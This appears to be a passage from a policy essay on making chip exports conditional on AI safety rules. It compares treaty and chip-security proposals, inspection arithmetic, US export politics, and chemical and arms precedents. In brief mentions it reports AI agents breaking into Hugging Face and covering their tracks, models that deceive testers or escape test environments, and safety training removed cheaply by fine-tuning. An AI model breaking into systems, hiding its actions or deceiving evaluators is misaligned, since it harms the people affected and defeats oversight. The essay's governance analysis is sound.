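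| Belfield | The state regulates its most advanced AI | An International AI Agency | Large numbers of advanced chips | Chips, plus help with research and access to AI |
| Gomes | The owner uses chips that report on training | A multilateral body with regional branches | Certification, then access to more computing | A wider market for chip makers, and funded pilot projects |
| rebuilding.tech | The chip maker builds in security features | BIS | Most licence-free sales to buyers in less trusted countries | The existing, higher sales limit |
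| If Anyone Builds It | The state limits training and declares every sizeable cluster | An International Superintelligence Agency | All AI chips and chipmaking equipment | A presumption that sales will go ahead |

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's title, "Chips for Peace," recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the international rules on civilian nuclear technology. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to prevent catastrophes. They would also commit to sharing the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and to stopping non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

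Developers would test each model for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. The agreement would not cover models without such abilities, so each state could treat them as it liked. For dangerous models, the rules would determine whether and how developers could release them. O'Keefe expects basic technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to be enough in many cases. Regulators would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.

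This is a full-scope conduct condition because it covers every frontier model that a member's companies develop or deploy, whichever chips they use. It would be enforced through export controls on chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights.

An intergovernmental organisation would publish the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. He suggests following the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and has its members review one another. The organisation could also send its own inspectors, and powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses.

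A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of further chips. Expulsion would also disadvantage the other members, because the expelled state would keep the chips it already had and the organisation would lose its right to inspect them.

O'Keefe proposes sharing benefits to give states a reason to join. Members in the Global South could choose among cheap access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local staff, and cash. But a state could take shared chips or model weights and then leave, and O'Keefe considers it crucial to design the plan to prevent this.

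Some forms of help are much easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. The safest benefits to share are therefore the ones that leave the recipient most dependent on the supplier. G42 pitches other governments on computing free of American law, which suggests that many of them want to avoid such dependence.

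O'Keefe also concedes that the plan works best when private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A state might be lenient towards its leading company for security reasons, and getting a government to regulate its own military's models would be even harder.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield starts with what each government would require at home:

- A developer planning a training run above a threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024, would notify the government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and regulators might have to approve the run.
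- It would protect the model's weights to a set standard, which would rise as models became more capable.
- Large data centers would report how customers used them, and auditors would check the reports.
- Independent testers would examine the finished model, and regulators could block its release.

An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that governments and companies followed them. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the government institutes that test AI models in several countries. Like the IAEA, it would also work to spread the technology's benefits.

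The Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's findings in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and makers and sellers record every transfer in a register. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it receives, and auditors check holders at random. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it.
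3. New chips must carry security hardware, which might report their location, limit how many chips can work together or stop them running without permission.
4. States that the agency has not found compliant can no longer import large numbers of advanced chips. A state can regain access by coming into compliance.

The first three phases contain only conditions to prevent chip diversion, so a government could complete them without setting any safety conditions. The Chip Security Act would put parts of these phases into law but has no equivalent of the fourth.

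Belfield models the fourth phase on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he describes the article too broadly, as barring exports to states that the IAEA has not found compliant. It covers only the supplied goods, and even the Nuclear Suppliers Group's wider 1992 rule requires only that a safeguards agreement be in force. Belfield's agency would have the much larger task of judging how well a state's regulators do their work.

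### Conditions built into the chip

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to chips and models pushes users towards places where nobody can see what they are doing. He would allow chips to be distributed more widely if their makers built in tamper-resistant modules that report how the chips are used.

The modules would at first enforce three rules. Training runs above a threshold would produce a signed record of the computation and the chips involved. Models as capable as the best current ones would run only as registered copies, so that nobody could duplicate them secretly. Chips would have to report at regular intervals, and those that failed to would lose some capability but not shut down.

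Gomes presents these rules as a way to make large-scale computing visible, and they do not limit what anyone may train or release. In a later version, the chips would also confirm that a developer had completed the required safety tests and declared limits on where and how it would use the model. Owners who broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, then lose their certification, and finally face export controls from the participating states.

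Millions of existing chips lack such modules. Gomes answers this objection by pointing to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over many years. If every new chip carried a module, the share of chips without one would shrink. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI reject this reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the paper behind the draft treaty. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right in the case of a rule about large training runs, because a cluster big enough for such a run is just as useful when the rest of the world has ten times as many chips.

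rebuilding.tech's plan is narrower. The Diffusion Rule let a company in most countries buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a smuggler could set up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each. The plan would cut this allowance to 200 for buyers in less trusted places, among them India, Malaysia and Singapore. A company could still buy 1,700 if BIS had certified the chips as "High Security". The plan therefore rewards secure chips by tightening the rules for ordinary ones. To collect 10,000 H100s in a year, a smuggler would need 50 shell companies instead of six.

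To win certification, a chip maker would have to show either that its chips can be verified to have stayed out of forbidden countries, or that they would perform much worse at forbidden uses, including training powerful models. If the maker chose only the first option, the certificate would guard only against diversion, and a buyer could train anything. The legal exception that the plan would amend disappeared with the Diffusion Rule, though BIS could attach the same test to the country licences it introduced in November 2026.

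Gomes expects even adversaries to operate under the constraints built into their chips, but Burga would not relax controls for China or Russia, arguing that a determined state could defeat any such feature. Burga's caution fits the evidence better for now, since nobody has shown that a commercial chip can resist a government that owns it and has time to take it apart.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

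The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Belfield's paper. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from the new agency, which could see the code and data and order a pause. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. The limit is below the roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations they estimate DeepSeek used for its 2025 model, R1.

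The chip rules cover any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, regardless of manufacturer. Each state would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared sites. It would update its register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count broken chips as working until the agency had certified their destruction. At peak eight-bit speed, 16 H100s would take almost exactly a year to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which supports the threshold, although the draft does not explain it with a calculation.

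States could expect approval to buy chips if they had joined the treaty and refusal if they had not. The *If Anyone Builds It* commentary treats the freedom to make and own chips without provoking other states as a reason to join. It is stricter about transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, because a state could join, build up its factories and then withdraw.

The treaty would bind exporters and buyers to the same limits, much as O'Keefe and Belfield would hold them to common standards. But its limits would stop most of the work that buyers want advanced chips for, so it is closer to disarmament than to a condition for supplying chips. The treaty is useful to other proposals for its inspection rules, which show what a full-scope condition on computing would involve.

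### One state under two conditions

Suppose a state's companies own 100,000 imported H100s and 20,000 equally fast chips made at home. The exporter requires developers to test any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more and show inspectors the results. Essential services, such as payment systems and hospital software, need 15,000 chips.

Under an item-specific condition, inspectors have a list of 100,000 serial numbers. They visit the data centers, match the chips to the list and read the records of what each cluster has done. They find every chip on the list. Of these, 15,000 are running essential services, and others are answering users' questions or training models. The developers have tested every large model. The inspectors have no right to ask about the other 20,000 chips, which are not on the list, and may not know which buildings they are in.

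Before the imports arrived, 15,000 of those 20,000 chips had to run essential services, which left 5,000. The imports took over that work, so all 20,000 are available for a model that nobody tests, just as foreign uranium can free domestic uranium for weapons.

| | No imports | Imports, item-specific condition | Imports, full-scope condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that inspectors can examine | 0 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
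| Home-made chips running essential services | 15,000 | 0 | Any number, but declared |
| Home-made chips free for untested training | 5,000 | 20,000 | Only those the state hides |
| Shortest time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the free chips | 117 days | 29 days | Depends on how many it hides |

Real training runs take longer than these minimums, but by the same factor in each column. If the home-made chips were half as fast, the secret run would take 58 days instead of 29. The exporter's chips have made an untested model four times as fast to train, even though all of them were used within the rules.

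Under a full-scope condition, the state declares all 120,000 chips, and the inspectors' main job is to check that number. For the domestically made chips they need the factory's records, because they cannot rely on a foreign seller's invoices. Suppose the records show that the factory has made 22,000 chips, and certificates show that 1,200 have been destroyed. There should be 20,800 left, but the inspectors count 20,000. The missing 800 could be a clerical error or a hidden cluster. Running at peak speed, 800 chips would need two years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the inspectors have time to investigate.

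Because a factory's records can also be false, the draft treaty would have inspectors track processors and high-bandwidth memory, the specialised memory that AI chips need, from the start of manufacture. Production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. Scher and colleagues would add power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspect sites. These measures would reveal to a foreign body the workings of an industry that the state may have built to escape foreign control.

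The two conditions are almost the same for a state with no chip industry, because an exporter's list already covers nearly every advanced chip in the country. The full-scope condition would require little more of the Emirates or Saudi Arabia than declaring the computing their companies rent abroad. It would mostly burden China, as the 1992 nuclear export rule mostly burdened India, Pakistan and Israel.

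Copying the nuclear wording would also leave out military computing, because IAEA agreements cover material in peaceful activities. If an AI agreement covered only peaceful computing and the state moved 6,000 of its home-made chips to its defence ministry, inspectors could no longer monitor a cluster able to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 97 days. O'Keefe's worry about governments' own models applies to these chips.

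### What inspectors would count

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the amount needed for a bomb is the same no matter who weighs it.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of chips that could finish a forbidden training run between two inspections. If *F* is the number of operations that the rule is concerned with, *s* the speed of one chip and *t* the time between inspections, that number is

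*N* = *F* ÷ (*s* × *t*).

With inspections every 90 days, completing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations between visits would take about 6,500 H100s at peak speed. Inspectors who could account for all but a few hundred chips could be confident that no such run had taken place.

This number shrinks over time, unlike the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, matching the ability of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 6,500 chips this year, about 2,200 next year and 240 in three years. By then, the 800 missing chips in the example would need 27 days instead of two years. Progress can also come suddenly. According to the same research, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation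 needed by a factor of seven.

Some dangerous changes to AI models take so little computation that counting chips or operations would not reveal them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safety training with ten specially written examples, for less than 20 cents.

Evaluations, which test a model's abilities, come closer to the purpose of a safety condition. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which argues for building the means to pause AI development, rejects them as the main trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Evaluations can also miss a known danger. If a certifier gave models 300 attempts at a dangerous task and passed those that never succeeded, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average would pass about 5 percent of the time, and one that succeeds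 once in a thousand would pass 74 percent of the time. Either model could do harm if many people used it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use evaluations to keep the computation threshold up to date. If a developer reached the best models' score with a fifth of the computation those models used, regulators would lower the threshold to match. The researchers suggest a wide safety margin and a broad range of tests, so that the result does not depend on predicting which danger will arise.

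This is the most practical of the proposed answers, because inspectors would still be counting chips. But it only sets the point at which scrutiny begins, and someone must still decide what happens above it. A buyer that accepted a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> might also see it lowered to 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. Under the draft treaty, the agency's head could change a threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. Few governments would build a data center on those terms without a vote in the council.

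The nuclear analogy is weakest on this point. Belfield compares agreed methods for testing AI models to IAEA safeguards "for assessing nuclear safety", but safeguards track nuclear material. The IAEA publishes safety standards separately, and national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe to run. Suppliers have almost never made safe operation a condition of sale. Nuclear trade therefore offers a tested method for counting a buyer's chips but very little guidance on judging the safety of its models.

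### Whose standard the buyer would meet

When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the United States set such requirements for chip buyers after that, it would be asking them to do something it did not require at home.

The United States could borrow a standard from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The Netherlands, an indispensable supplier because it is home to ASML, is already bound by the Act and could ask others to match it. But Washington would have to enforce a European standard on Emirati companies without imposing it on American ones.

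Microsoft's deal with G42 relied instead on company policies, which need no law but which the seller can rewrite.

O'Keefe and Belfield would have an international body set the standard. O'Keefe admits that its content is still an open question, since nobody yet knows how to solve all the problems of AI safety. The time needed to reach agreement is another difficulty, because a training run takes only months. Belfield notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its model for full-scope inspections until the early 1970s.

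Export conditions can work even if the exporter does not meet them. Since 1978, the United States has required buyers of its nuclear technology to accept full-scope safeguards that it does not accept itself. But most of those buyers had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised this difference and promised them peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament in return. No such treaty covers AI chips. A chip-exporting country that first required its own developers to pass the tests it set for buyers would at least know whether the tests worked.

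### Incentives, fairness and stockpiles

Belfield argues that the agreement needs only a few active members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps in making advanced chips. Once these countries regulate frontier AI at home, they will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers by having no rules. Such a state could undercut their companies and release models that harm them.

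The argument depends on the supplier governments having safety rules that a haven could undercut. A government that does not regulate its own developers loses nothing to a haven, and its chip makers gain a customer by selling to one. Five governments can agree more easily than 48, but any one of them could hold up a change, as France did in the 1970s.

A stricter condition would give more states a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Belfield replies that these incentives already exist under current export controls, and that smuggling is "relatively small and insignificant". But Grunewald and Fist later gave a middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, which is more than all the imports in the example above. Belfield's expectation that rivals are years from making their own advanced chips in quantity has held up better.

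Belfield accepts that critics could see the agreement as unfair, like another Non-Proliferation Treaty that divides states allowed to have a dangerous technology from those that are not. He expects large buyers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. He replies that American controls already restrict access to chips around the world, and that an agreement would at least offer a way to loosen them.

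That reply has weakened since 2024. The Emirates' largest buyers have been able to import chips without individual licences since July 2026, so a safety condition would take something away from them. The condition would offer China a way out of export controls, but Belfield also thinks the agency will probably consist of American allies and exclude China. Such an agency would have to inspect and certify China without giving it a say in the standards, or the condition would amount to a ban. O'Keefe leaves membership open and warns that the plan would be much weaker without China if China built its own supply of advanced chips.

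Gomes deals with fairness more directly. Regional bodies, perhaps under the African Union or Mercosur, would do the checking, so that buyers would not answer only to Washington. Switching chips off would require digital signatures from several parties, so no single government or company could do it alone, and a public log would record every shutdown. The joint agency that let Argentina and Brazil accept inspectors is an encouraging precedent for regional checking. But the regional bodies would be reading reports from modules designed by American companies, and they would need the skill to check that the reports were accurate.

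Buyers could also stockpile chips before the conditions took effect. Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations soon outperform old ones and a state without access to the new ones can't compete with the leading developers.

Whether that is enough depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. Belfield expects the largest training runs to reach 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030. A stock of 100,000 H100s would take 16 years to perform that many, so it would be nearly useless if only the largest models are dangerous. But if a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations is dangerous, the same stock could train one in six days. Scher and colleagues' estimate of falling requirements points towards this more worrying case, since old chips could train more capable models each year even as they fell behind new ones.

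Of the five designs, only MIRI's draft has a detailed procedure for the chips a departing state already has. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand its large clusters over to the agency's control or make them permanently unusable. Like a right of return over reactor fuel, this depends on the departing government's cooperation. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have more reason to expel the inspectors than to give notice. In that case, the draft lets other members sabotage the state's data centers or destroy them by military force as a last resort.

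## Whether exporting governments will ask for safety rules

A safety condition needs an exporting government that wants to impose it. The United States has the most leverage over chip buyers, and since 2025 it has used that leverage to get investment, revenue and protection against diversion.

### What the United States wants from chip exports

In the foreword to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, Trump wrote that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The executive order behind the American AI Exports Program, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to have the world adopt American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". CNAS (2025) described the administration's approach as a move from restricting exports to promoting them.

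The order's wording allows for exporting rules as well as hardware. But according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, the plan proposed no new federal regulation of AI. It offered full export packages to countries that joined an American alliance. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objected that this treated the rest of the world as a market for either the United States or China to supply.

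Officials have mostly argued for exports as a way to gain market share. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said "Winning the AI race = market share", according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), which opposes the exports. Michael Kratsios compared AI with 5G networks, where Huawei won foreign customers because the United States had no comparable package to offer.

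AI Frontiers replies that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia chip can run any developer's model. Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. Dean Ball, the main author of the export order, has acknowledged that Washington could end up subsidizing foreign data centers that run Chinese models. That worry could lead the United States to set conditions on how buyers use chips, but the aim would be to sell American models rather than to have models tested for safety.

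By November 2026 the administration had narrower aims for China. Trump said he wanted to sell it only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured sales and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Neither is known to have proposed asking for safety commitments in return.

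### Why safety terms are missing

One possible explanation is that Washington values other demands more. The Emirates promised $1.4 trillion of investment, and the H200 sales carried a 25 percent tariff. But a safety term need not displace such demands. If a buyer would accept terms costing up to $10 billion for a batch of chips, and Washington asked for $8 billion of investment and $1 billion of security measures, there would still be room for a $100 million testing programme. The buyer might object more to showing Americans its unreleased models than to the cost.

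The difference lies more in who benefits. Investment goes to particular American companies, and a president can announce it. If G42 tests its models properly, the benefit is preventing an accident, possibly in another country, and no company has a strong reason to lobby for that.

Each extra demand on China also risks retaliation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, points out that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and that American data centers need Chinese components.

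A second possibility is that the United States has no binding federal safety standard to pass on. In June 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the legislation his company had helped to pass, he named only state transparency laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further at the federal level. Outside testers would examine the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model's release.

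Such a law would give BIS approved testers and a standard to cite in licences. Without the law, BIS would have to write the standard itself. But the missing standard can't fully explain why BIS hasn't required testing. President Biden's order on reporting safety tests was still in force when BIS published the Diffusion Rule, yet none of the rule's 19 conditions covered testing. BIS could also ask for something modest today, such as the disclosures that state laws already require of developers.

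The administration argues that buyers could turn to China. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned in 2025 that China was exporting Huawei chips to developing countries. In December of that year, AI Frontiers replied, as Biden officials had argued earlier, that China had too few chips to export. It estimated Huawei's output that year at 805,000 chips and noted that Huawei did not plan a chip to match the H200 until late 2027. By September 2026 the threat was more concrete. According to NDTV, Huawei had bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government, and American officials were rushing to prepare a counteroffer.

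But competition would be a reason to drop every burdensome condition, and the United States has continued to add conditions against diversion. In November it imposed licence requirements on Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries that Huawei would presumably like to supply. Fear of losing customers may explain why the United States would hesitate to add a burdensome safety condition, but it doesn't explain why the country accepts that risk to prevent diversion and not to promote safety.

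A simpler explanation is that the president does not want safety rules of this kind. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that would help China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He has also said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). A government that regards safety rules as a handicap has little reason to require them of its customers, unless it wants to slow those customers down.

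### The events of 2026

Several events in 2026 made governments and companies more concerned about safety. In July nearly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and covered their tracks. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, stresses that no Chinese model or laboratory took part. There is no public sign that any government responded by proposing a condition on chip exports. Such a condition would not have prevented the break-in, because it would bind foreign buyers and OpenAI is American. But an exporter might want buyers to report incidents like this one.

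In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted the United States to deny China the chips, not to offer them in exchange for safety commitments.

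One safety argument for denying chips is that a country with a long lead in AI can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic has also argued, in an essay that China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering", that democracies should use their lead in computing to shape the rules for AI. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. Denial also gives up the chance to trade chips for safety commitments, because a government that expects no chips whatever it does gains nothing by accepting safety rules.

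The law professor Peter Salib came closest to tying a slowdown to trade. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argued that China would never accept a slowdown that kept it permanently in second place. He wanted the United States to threaten to throttle trade unless China agreed to a slowdown that bound both countries. Unlike a condition of supply, this proposal starts with a threat and holds the supplier to the same limits as the buyer. A threat over chips alone would probably be weak, since China has turned away most of the H200s it could have had.

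On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Nothing in the published account suggests that Nvidia promised to ask its largest customers for the same measures.

The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile kept their talks on AI apart from their disputes over chips:

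- In May, when Trump visited Beijing, the two sides discussed AI safety but signed nothing. The US trade representative said chip controls never came up, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.
- On 20 September Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. Chip controls were not on the agenda for those talks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026).
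- Later that week Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither promised to slow anything down, as SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, noted.
- In November they met again in Shenzhen, and Trump announced that they would set "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details.

Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. The leaders met on 19 November, the day BIS's rule on remote access took effect. Bessent's department had helped write it. In one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he discussed both the military agreement and the tighter limits on chips but presented them as separate matters,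 although he was perhaps as well placed as anyone in Washington to trade one for the other.

*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that officials should keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, because Beijing already suspects that Washington will use safety as a pretext for containing China. Separation lets China refuse any commitment without losing anything, but the argument for it is still stronger than the argument against it, because chips would probably win few concessions from China. The argument for separation is much weaker for the Emirates or Malaysia, which have no safety talks with Washington to protect.

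According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Sacks gave a different reason for not bargaining with China over AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He is right that outsiders can't count the chips China makes itself without its help. But IAEA safeguards exist because governments did not trust one another, and a supplier can ask for verification.

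In 2026 the United States briefly restricted foreign access to AI models, though not chips, in the name of safety. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the curbs on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). The curbs limited who could use the American models and did not address how foreign developers build their own.

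### Other exporting governments

Four other governments could withhold something AI chips require, and China sells its own chips. None of these governments is known to have asked a buyer for AI safety commitments.

| Government | What it could withhold | AI law at home | Main export controls on chips and chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | EU AI Act, with duties for the largest models | Licences for advanced machines, on security grounds |
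| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | A 2025 law without penalties | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | A 2026 law with safety duties for the largest models | International lists of sensitive goods |
| Taiwan | The manufacture of most advanced chips | A law of general principles | Licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
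| China | Huawei's AI chips | Binding rules for AI services offered to its public | No published safety conditions |

The Netherlands and South Korea both have binding rules for the largest AI models, but neither requires its export customers to follow them. This is some evidence against the idea that the United States asks for no safety commitments because it has no standard of its own. However, Dutch and South Korean exporters are further from AI developers than Nvidia is. ASML sells to chip factories, and South Korean memory makers sell to companies that build AI processors. A Dutch condition on model testing would have to pass from ASML to a factory, then to a chip designer, a data center and finally a developer.

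These governments also have limited freedom to act alone. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure, and US law already covers many chips and memory products made in Taiwan and South Korea. Pax Silica, the coalition Washington launched in December 2025 with Japan and South Korea among its first members, would be a natural place to agree on a common safety condition, but its purpose is to secure supply chains.

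Taiwan has tried using chip sales to press a political demand of its own. In September 2025 it announced that it would restrict chip sales to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the planned restrictions within days. The dispute was about Taiwan's status, which matters far more to its government than a foreign developer's test results.

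China has more binding AI law than the United States has at the federal level, but it would not automatically apply to Huawei's foreign customers. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao, explains that the duties fall on companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. They would not cover a Huawei data center in Egypt that served Egyptians. China's newer safety framework covers models that deceive their testers or escape from test environments, but it is only guidance. Five of China's ten leading developers published no safety results with any model in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times.

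If Huawei begins exporting AI chips in large numbers, it will be trying to win customers from Nvidia, and safety terms would make its offer less attractive. A safety condition common to all suppliers would therefore need China's agreement before Chinese exports grew. France belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years before it accepted the group's main rule.

### Conditions on chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens members' chemical industries to inspection. It also restricts trade with non-members, with different rules for each of three lists of chemicals. Members may not send non-members anything on the first list, which includes nerve agents. Since April 2000 the ban has also covered the second list, mostly weapons ingredients that have some industrial uses. Non-members can still buy chemicals on the third list, which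 industry uses in bulk, if their government certifies what the chemicals are for and promises not to pass them on.

This rule is close to a full-scope condition, because a buyer's government must join the treaty and accept inspection of its industry, whoever supplied the chemicals. It also binds every exporting member, so no member can win customers by asking for less.

The clearest evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions on non-members changed minds comes from the United States. Its chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, warning that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect.

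Membership has since grown from 87 states to 193, though many would have joined without the trade rules. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still not members in 2025. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, not because it had lost access to chemicals. International investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. As with South Korea's nuclear programme, joining did not end the conduct the treaty was meant to stop.

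Taiwan can't join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, so its companies face the restrictions even though its government has promised to follow the treaty. An AI agreement that allowed only members to buy chips would face the same problem, and in this case Taiwan would be the main manufacturer.

### Conditions on arms and surveillance technology

A safety condition would depend on the recipient's conduct, as human-rights conditions do. Since 1976 US law has barred security assistance, including arms sales, to governments that consistently commit gross human-rights violations. The law allows exceptions, and presidents have hardly ever applied the ban.

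In February 2024 President Biden required governments receiving American weapons to give written assurances that they would obey the laws of war and would not obstruct American humanitarian aid. In May the State Department reported that it was reasonable to conclude that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its obligations. It still accepted Israel's assurances as credible, and most deliveries continued. President Trump cancelled the requirement in February 2025.

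The State Department was judging a close ally and had strong reasons to keep supplying it. The Commerce Department would be in a similar position if it had to decide whether G42's safety tests were good enough, because American companies' investments would be at stake. A Dutch appeal court, by contrast, ordered the government in February 2024 to stop sending F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel. Campaigners could bring that case because the Dutch criteria for arms exports were law and a court could apply them. Outsiders could not bring a similar case over a safety condition in a confidential licence.

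Refusing to supply companies has had more effect than asking them for promises. In November 2021 BIS put NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and dissidents, on its Entity List. NSO ran into financial trouble, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37. That year the European Union also began requiring licences for surveillance tools that might be used for internal repression. Other spyware companies kept selling from countries with looser rules.

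The chemical manufacturers' lobbying suggests that pressure for a safety condition might come from American AI developers. If Congress passed something like Amodei's proposal, foreign rivals using the same Nvidia chips would undercut them, as Belfield describes. The developers would then have a commercial reason to ask Washington to make the same tests a condition of chip licences, though Nvidia would have one to resist.
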